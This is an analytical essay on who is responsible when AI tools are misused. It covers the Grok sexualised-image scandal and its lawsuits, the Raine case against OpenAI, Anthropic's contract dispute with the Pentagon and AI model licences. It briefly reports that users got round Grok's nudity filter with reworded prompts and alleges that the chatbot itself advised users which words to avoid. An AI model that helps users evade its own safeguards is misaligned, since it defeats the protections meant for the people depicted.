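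Happe and Cito's criticism is a little too harsh on USENIX. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX told authors to list the harms they had reduced and those they had not, describe the steps they had taken, and justify the decision to publish. It also warned them against deciding first and then finding an argument, and said that not publishing is sometimes the right choice. Happe and Cito want authors to answer nearly the same questions. However, authors could still answer that they had reduced none of the danger from misuse, and the guidelines did not make that answer grounds for automatic rejection.

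Repeating the audit on papers written under the 2026 rules could show whether researchers took more precautions or only wrote longer statements. An interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that conferences run "a little too many experiments without evaluating them". USENIX has already made the ethics appendix "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)" for its 2027 conference, although reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject papers on ethical grounds.

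The open science appendix remains compulsory, and authors must use it to say where others can find their code or explain why they can't provide it. USENIX accepts the risk of misuse as an explanation. From 2027, researchers will therefore have to give written reasons for withholding a hacking agent, but they may have to give written reasons for releasing one to everyone only if a reviewer asks.

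## Grok's sexualised images and the blaming of users

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed users when people made sexualised images of women and children with its chatbot Grok at the turn of 2026. Yet xAI still controlled Grok, which runs on the company's own servers, unlike researchers who publish a hacking agent and give up control of it on release.

### From a bikini joke to national bans

Grok has an account on X, formerly Twitter, that replies publicly when anyone tags it under a post. In December 2025 xAI made image generation and editing available to all users, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could now reply to a stranger's photo of herself, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and have the altered picture appear under the original.

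The trend for sexualised Grok images took off after 31 December, when Musk asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini. Lawyers for three girls describe the following days in a *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026) against xAI. Users got round a limit on nudity by asking for transparent bikinis. On 1 January, a member of xAI's technical staff replied to a user who had pointed out that Grok would alter photographs of children, so at least one employee knew about this by then. The next day, Musk posted "Poor Grok" with a laughing emoji.

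Around the same time, another X user wrote that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for what someone writes with it. Musk answered on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that X's safety team then announced the same rule for anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content".

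The best-known estimate of the scale comes from Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher who analysed the images that Grok's account posted on X during 24 hours in early January. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that rate, the day's total would be about 160,000. The count excluded images made privately in the Grok app, and it didn't distinguish people who had agreed to be pictured, as Musk had to his own bikini picture, from those who hadn't.

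The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. That is more than 11,000 sexualised images an hour. The earlier estimate covers a different period and may not count the same things, so the gap between the two isn't surprising.

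Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and other countries opened or widened investigations. On about 9 January xAI limited image editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Musk wrote that day that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" (Sherwood News, *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*). Even if this was true, it did not answer complaints about Grok's images of children in bikinis.

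Later on 14 January, xAI announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. The change applied to everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). A group of 35 attorneys general still wrote to the company asking it to do more, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026).

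### What blaming the user leaves out

In its statement, X treated Grok's images as if users had made them elsewhere and uploaded them. In Bandura's terms, the company was displacing responsibility onto its users.

The statement is partly right. People who asked for these images did something wrong, some of them committed crimes, and X was entitled to ban and report them. But blaming users fully doesn't rule out blaming the company too. If a man asks for a fake nude of a colleague, the company that supplies it in seconds may be responsible for supplying it, even though he is responsible for asking.

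The pen comparison fails for much the same reason as the face-swapping developers' comparison with paint: the tool does the skilled part. A Grok user typed one sentence, and xAI's system made the picture and published it from an account the company runs.

The company has a better argument than comparing Grok to a pen, which is that its terms prohibited this material. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes Musk as writing in January that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity only for imaginary adults. No filter catches every disguised request, and some people work hard at disguising them. If each successful trick made the provider liable, providers would have to refuse many harmless requests, and the people who set out to cause harm could blame the provider.

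I think this is a good defence when a user spends an evening engineering prompts, but it doesn't cover the requests that made Grok notorious. Users could simply ask for a woman to be put in a bikini, and until mid-January the system would do it.

### What the company could change

xAI can't say that strangers run Grok on their own computers, as a volunteer who has published a face-swapping program truthfully can. Every request reaches xAI's servers before Grok generates an image, and Salvaggio lists several points at which a company in that position decides what the tool produces.

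| Stage | What a hosting company can do | What is known or alleged about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Remove sexual images from the training data | The class action alleges that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards |
| Standing instructions | Tell the model what to refuse | Published instructions banned child abuse material, but also said that "teenage" or "girl" need not mean underage |
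| User's request | Reject it or rewrite it | The British politician Jess Asato, who is suing, says the company's system added graphic details to requests |
| Finished picture | Check it before anyone sees it | The system already marked some pictures as unsuitable for work, but still published them |
| Publication | Keep the picture private or withhold it | Grok's account posted pictures directly on X |

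Salvaggio concedes that companies have less control over the answer to any single prompt than over the range of possible answers. The January restrictions are the best evidence of how much control xAI had. Two weeks after Musk's bikini picture, the company had changed who could edit images on X and which edits they could request. It did this without recalling anything or asking users to install an update.

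Restricting image editing to subscribers is harder to judge. Payment details make abusers easier to identify, which fits the company's promise that they will face consequences. But Virginia's attorney general argues that the paywall did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable".

The later restrictions were also incomplete. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users warned that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). The difficulty of blocking such requests may explain some of the failures, but it hardly explains those where the user stated outright that the person had not agreed. Virginia also alleges that people could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website, which would mean that the company had not applied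 the restrictions there.

xAI also had reason to expect this misuse. It had advertised Grok since 2023 as a system that would answer "spicy" questions that others rejected, and in October 2025 it announced a "Spicy Mode" for video. Advertising sexual content is different from advertising sexual content about real people who have not consented, but a company that lets users generate sexual images and edit strangers' photographs should expect some of them to combine the two.

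### The lawsuits

The developer's name varies between lawsuits. It was xAI in January 2026, when it also owned X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February. The AI business was then called SpaceXAI, and in October it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

The girls' lawyers filed the class action in a California federal court on 16 March. The three plaintiffs are from Tennessee, and two were still minors when they sued. One learned in December 2025, before the trend on X, that someone she knew had turned ordinary photographs of her, including a school yearbook picture, into sexual images. The lawyers call each such image "the model's own creation", arguing that the user controls nothing after the prompt. They accuse xAI of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material, and of negligence and defective design.

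According to the complaint, the abuser used another company's app, which relied on Grok. xAI can therefore blame that company as well as the user. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that xAI keeps its model on its own servers even when it licenses it, so the images were made there whichever app the abuser opened. They allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove. If they are right, xAI could have checked the images itself. Their case against xAI fails unless they can connect the images to Grok.

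Asato, a Labour MP, filed her claim at the High Court in London on 3 June. Users had made pictures of her in a bikini and a video showing preparations for a sexual assault. She is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and argues that xAI is liable even though other people wrote the prompts (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*).

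SpaceXSI's defence became public in November through Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that the rest could not breach her privacy because any reasonable person would recognise them as fictitious. On data protection, it argues among other things that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

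The privacy argument may succeed in law, but it is only about what counts as private information. The argument about prompts is about who is responsible for the pictures, and it is true but incomplete. Asato answers that the company built the model, rewrote the requests, collected images from the internet and published the results, yet "claims it is a neutral bystander".

Meanwhile, xAI began suing users. On 14 July it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. This is apparently the first case in which an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). By late November, the company was suing at least two people.

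xAI stated in the July complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests (quoted in Geo News, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'*, 2026). The figures are evidence of enforcement, and some of the arrests may have protected children from further harm. There was about one arrest for every 300 reports, though several reports can concern the same person and investigations take time.

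The figures also weaken the idea that misuse is the user's responsibility alone, because a company that can find and suspend 52,222 accounts can see much of what its users do. xAI also complained that the man had exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage", much as the face-swapping project's leader had feared for the project's reputation. Winning the case would establish that the user broke the rules, but not that the company had taken enough care.

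On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. They rely on consumer protection law, so much of their case concerns what the companies told people about safeguards, and less of it depends on who counts as the maker of a picture. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says in his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that "false reassurances" misled millions of Virginians with accounts on X. The companies cannot defend themselves against that claim by showing that users were guilty. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice.

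*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports SpaceXSI's response that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that anyone who tries to make such material should be prosecuted. X's safety team said that the users had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Virginia's investigators allege that the chatbot itself advised users which words to avoid, which would mean that some of the circumvention took little effort.

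New Mexico followed with a lawsuit on 1 December and also named Musk personally, as MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reports. The state alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies. Those warnings could matter a great deal if the state can prove them, especially any that came before the launch. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that technology companies can't expose families to foreseeable harm and then "claim they have no responsibility", according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026).

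### What the courts have not decided

As of early December 2026, these remain allegations. Courts have so far ruled only on preliminary matters, not on whether Grok's developer is liable for the images. In September, for example, a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok users had targeted, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

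In a separate privacy case, a judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the company's terms of service, as reported in Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That dispute was about a clause on where users may sue, but a company also can't expect rules that few users have seen to restrain them much, though nobody needs to read the terms to know that sexual images of children are forbidden.

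In the United States, liability may depend largely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from being held responsible for what their users post. If courts treat Grok's pictures as users' content, the law will largely match X's comparison with uploading. Salvaggio cites John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who argues that a model's output is new information and that it is disingenuous to call its developer a mere publisher of other people's content. Bergmayer's description seems more accurate, because the pictures did not exist until the company's servers made them, but the legal question is unsettled.

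Legislatures can also regulate the tools directly. Musk's company challenged a Minnesota law against sexually explicit AI deepfakes, and in September a federal judge declined to block it, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises both Musk and "nudify" apps but still considers the law too broad.

### When the user is the person harmed

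OpenAI made a related argument in a very different case. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that Adam's misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. It said its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

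Defendants usually have to raise every available defence at this stage or risk losing it, so the wording may reflect legal routine more than anyone's moral view. OpenAI could also reasonably dispute what caused the death, since it said his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT.

But blaming the user means something different in the Raine case, because Adam Raine was the person who died, whereas the people who targeted Asato were using Grok against somebody else. OpenAI's argument is therefore much closer to what Bandura means by attribution of blame. Terms of service backed by the threat of a ban or prosecution may deter someone who wants to humiliate a colleague, but they are unlikely to protect a teenager in a crisis, whose distress is part of the reason safeguards are needed. A company with very many users can foresee that some will be young and suicidal, even if it can't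 foresee which ones.

### Video recorders, file sharing and intent

American courts have dealt with makers of dual-use products before, most clearly in copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued to hold Sony liable for customers who copied programmes with its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. A maker of such a product is not liable merely because it knows that some buyers will break the law.

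*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) added an exception for companies that distribute a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. Grokster, a file-sharing service, had tried to attract users of Napster, an earlier service known for pirated music. It had also not tried to filter out pirated files, though the Court said that this alone would not be enough to make a company liable.

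The Court narrowed liability further in *Cox v. Sony Music* in March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers it knew had been accused of piracy. The Court held that to be liable, a provider must intend the infringement, not just know about it. A plaintiff can show intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

These copyright rules don't decide the Grok cases, which rest on other laws, but they suggest how each side would argue. Grok has many lawful uses, which favours the company. The plaintiffs would point to "Spicy Mode" as encouragement, and the company would answer that it had encouraged adult fiction, not the undressing of real people.

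Musk once defended Spicy Mode by recalling how VHS beat Betamax, apparently alluding to the pornography available on VHS. The comparison helps him less in court, because Sony's contact with its customers ended when it sold them a recorder, while xAI takes part each time someone asks Grok for a picture. Cox also had continuing contact with its customers and still won, but it only carried files that other people had made. The class action accuses xAI of making the images itself. If a court accepts that, the company's intentions towards its users will matter much less than what its servers produced.

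## Military customers and the limits companies set

xAI blamed customers who had broken its rules. A company that sells AI to an army can defer to its customer instead, because the customer is a government that has to obey the law and, in a democracy, answers to voters. The company may then conclude that whatever the army does with the AI is the government's responsibility. Thousands of Google employees rejected this reasoning in 2018, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rejected part of it in 2026.

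### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. Google supplied some of the AI, and the analysis fed into the military's process for choosing targets, as Nolan reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

The Pentagon, Google and Google's employees described the system differently. The Pentagon wanted to turn its data into "actionable intelligence and insights", according to Global News. Google said that the technology would "save lives and save people from having to do highly tedious work", as quoted in Greig's *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department* (2018). Google also said that the software would use only unclassified data and would flag images for human review, according to 9to5Google. Google employees called it a "customised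 AI surveillance engine" in an open letter printed by IT-Online (2018).

Google's description may have been accurate, but it mentions only the people who watch the footage, not the people in it or what might happen to them after an analyst looks at a flagged image. In that respect it resembles a euphemism, though it evidently did not reassure Google's own staff.

Nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its part in Project Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". They also wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. About a dozen employees resigned. Fortune (2018) reported that one had become "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns.

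Google decided not to renew its Maven contract with the Pentagon. In June 2018 it also published principles that ruled out projects "likely to cause overall harm", according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The company pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

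In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a company blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. This is a good reason to work with democratic armies but a weaker one to drop the pledge, since a company can help a democracy defend itself and still decline some of the work.

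### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human decision.

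In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave largely practical reasons. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also said AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

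Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he considers illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In their stated positions, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could limit it by contract.

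On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

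Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The following week Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

### Two designations, two rulings

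Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, did not cover the company. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it can't alter, shut down or observe a model running on military systems. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

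The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

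On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic may have no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military will want new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deceptive, subversive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

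The two rulings conflict less than the results suggest, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. A developer who can shape what a tool does normally bears more responsibility for its misuse. But under the majority's reasoning, that ability also helped the government classify the developer as a risk. A supplier that wants to avoid the label now has a reason to keep less control over its tools, or at least to avoid using that control.

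On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, as Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026).

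Morse wrote on 20 November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, since it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation stands in the meantime. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

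### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Trump's order. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. Google signed in late April. Its contract is not public, but eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* repeats wording first reported by the news site The Information, and Tom's Hardware reports the phrase on permitted use.

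| Subject | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "for all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | "not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance" |
| Autonomous weapons | Not to direct them independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Should not be used for them "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
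| Company's control | "full discretion over our safety stack" | No right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making"; must help adjust safety filters on request |

Suppose an agency buys the phone-location records of a million Americans from a data broker and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance in practice. Anthropic's terms would have prohibited this use. OpenAI's first published wording prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left unclear how much constraint would be enough. On 2 March OpenAI added the sentence in the table and another that explicitly covers purchased data, so its contract now appears to forbid the protest list. Google and the Pentagon agreed that Google's AI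 "should not" do this, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon cannot be forced to comply.

Words such as "unconstrained" and "appropriate" suggest limits but let the military's own lawyers decide where those limits lie. This wording also obscures the people under surveillance, much as Google's account of Maven did.

OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids. The policy it cites requires human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules. However, the published wording gives a date only for the policy on testing such weapons, not for the clause on human control. Within days, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) asked in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* whether a contract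 could fix the law in this way.

OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It runs its models in the cloud behind its own safety filters, and staff with security clearance work on the deployment. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That is probably true of a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send their coordinates to a weapon, with only the filters, the staff and the contract to prevent it.

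### Who should decide what is acceptable

Hegseth's argument has merit, despite the insults that came with it. An army can't function if its suppliers choose which of its operations to support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's executives had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. An officer with minutes to respond to a missile attack should not have to wait for a software company to answer the phone.

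Amodei was not elected, and although voters can remove a government and courts and legislators can restrain it, they have much less control over a company's terms of service. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier's owner refused to let an army defend an ally the owner disliked. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses". On this view, a developer who defers to the government is declining a power that no private company should have. Anthropic accepted much of this argument, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

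The opposing case begins with Bandura's displacement of responsibility, which is easiest when the authority is legitimate. The law determines what a government may do, but not whether a company should help. If a supplier refuses, the government can still buy elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. In court, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

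Democratic control was also weaker than the argument for deference implies. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI in April. The Pentagon can change its own policies without a vote, and when a use is classified, voters may never learn about the decisions they are supposed to judge.

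The government should decide which operations to carry out, and a company should decide what it is willing to supply and answer for that choice. Separating these decisions resolves much of the disagreement. The case for deferring to the government is stronger after the sale, because soldiers may die if a supplier imposes a new limit during an operation. Anthropic had stated its limits in advance and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which answers most of this objection, but not the one about the phone call.

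Deference is also more reasonable where the government can check the matter for itself. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, so it can judge the model's reliability itself, even if Anthropic knows about failures that the tests miss. Deference is less reasonable for surveillance. Amodei's main doubt there was about gaps in the law, and people can't complain about secret surveillance they don't know about, so a company that leaves the question to the law is relying on protection that may not exist.

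Anthropic's limit is open to criticism too. Its ban covered mass surveillance of Americans only, although surveillance can also harm people in other countries, who have no vote in the United States. In his essay on the subject, Amodei was concerned with democracies turning AI on their own citizens. That explains the limit, but it would not reassure people in other countries.

### What protest, resignation and contracts achieved

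The 2018 protest helped end Google's work on Maven and produced a pledge that lasted more than six years. In 2026 close to 600 employees signed a letter against the new Pentagon deal, and the number later grew to around a thousand, but Google went ahead. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Some staff did not know about the deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Giving way to employees in 2018 had lost Google one contract, but by April 2026 the government's treatment of Anthropic had shown that a company could lose more than that.

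Google kept some of its limits. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The withdrawal came before the letter, so the protest did not cause it.

The effect of the 2018 resignations is hard to separate from that of the letter. At least one senior employee left OpenAI over its deal. Resigning ends a person's own contribution, as Redmon's departure from computer vision did, but it also gives up any influence inside the company. Staying does not guarantee influence. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal and called the result "Shameful".

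Customers may have achieved more than employees did in 2026. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300% in the days after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company added stronger wording on surveillance within three days of the deal. OpenAI's employees had also objected, so the uninstalls were probably not the only reason for the apology and the new wording.

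Anthropic's contract terms lasted about two years, but the company had no way of knowing whether the military kept to them. It did hear about one operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited the executive's question as a reason for distrust. It was the kind of hard question that Widder and Nafus want companies along a supply chain to ask each other.

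Anthropic feared that refusing would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 if the full ban took effect. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation.

Technical limits could reveal or block a forbidden use as it happens, which Anthropic's contract could not do. OpenAI says its system can verify compliance independently, but the company has published no evidence of how well this works on classified tasks. Google agreed to help change its filters when the government asks.

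In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. OpenAI had already signed its agreement with the Pentagon, and Google signed about six weeks later.

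## Licences and hosting rules in open-source communities

Anthropic could write its limits into a contract because it had a customer to negotiate with. A developer who gives a model away has only the licence to set out what people who download it may do with it. The face-swapping project's licence followed Freedom 0 and allowed every use. Since 2022, many developers of open-weight models have chosen licences that forbid some uses, and the sites that host the models have written their own rules.

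### How a licence restricts use

A licence of this kind lets people use a model on condition that they avoid certain activities. Someone who breaks the condition may be infringing copyright or breaking a contract, and the owner can sue.

The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, forbids eleven kinds of use, including harassing people, exploiting minors, giving medical advice and breaking any law. None mentions sexual images of people who have not consented, so a developer who objected to such an image would have to rely on a broader clause, such as the one on harassment.

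Suppose a small firm downloads Stable Diffusion, trains it further to draw portraits and sells access to the result. Under the licence, the firm's version is a derivative of the original. The firm may charge customers and add terms, but it has to include the same eleven restrictions in its own agreement and require its customers to comply. A customer who uses the portraits to harass a neighbour has broken the firm's terms as well.

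It is much less clear who can enforce the restrictions. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, could not tell whether the firm, the original developers or the neighbour could do so, or whether the firm has to act against a customer who ignores them. The licence calls its copyright permission "irrevocable" and sets out no procedure for ending it after a breach. It reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developers cannot reach a copy on a stranger's computer. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, advises developers to talk to the user first, then ask the hosting site to remove the model, and go to court only in exceptional cases.

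Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) sets conditions on the use of software, drawn largely from human rights treaties. They forbid torture, forced labour and arbitrary interference with someone's privacy without written consent, among other things. Developers can add modules that exclude, for example, military organisations or companies that supply the police. Anyone who passes on the software, or something built from it, must pass on the licence too. A user who breaks the conditions loses all rights to the software unless they put things right within 30 days of being notified.

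The Hippocratic License 3.0 lets the people harmed sue under it themselves, so they don't have to persuade a developer to sue for them. Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)* explains that other ethical licences seldom help victims directly. The main remedy under HL 3.0 is an injunction, a court order to stop using the software. The Organization for Ethical Source considers the licence enforceable but concedes that no court has tested it. Corporate Accountability Lab, which helped write it, offers developers free legal advice but won't take their cases to court.

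### Adoption and enforcement

OpenRAIL licences, which allow free commercial use, covered 0.54% of the model repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 9.81% by the end of January 2023, according to figures cited by Gorwa and Veale in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024). A year later RAIL was the second most common type of licence, and *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) attributes much of its use for image generators to Stable Diffusion.

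McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL and similar licences accounted for 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than 650,000. Some prominent developers have moved away from restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. The Hippocratic License belongs to a smaller movement, whose licences have had "relatively limited" adoption, according to The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*.

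Licence restrictions often disappear before a model reaches its users. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into about 136,000 software projects. When a model had a licence written for machine learning, which often restricts use, only 0.4% of the projects kept that type of licence. Including other licence types, Jewitt and colleagues classed 35.5% of the links between models and projects as licence violations.

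The study measured missing licence terms rather than misuse, so it doesn't show that a third of the projects did anything harmful. Some of the violations are also debatable. The researchers found projects by searching for code that calls a model by name, and a program that only downloads a model when someone runs it doesn't pass on a copy. An older set of European Union compatibility rules, which does not cover the special terms in AI licences, flagged only 3.2% of the links. Still, a person using one of these programs would probably never see the restrictions.

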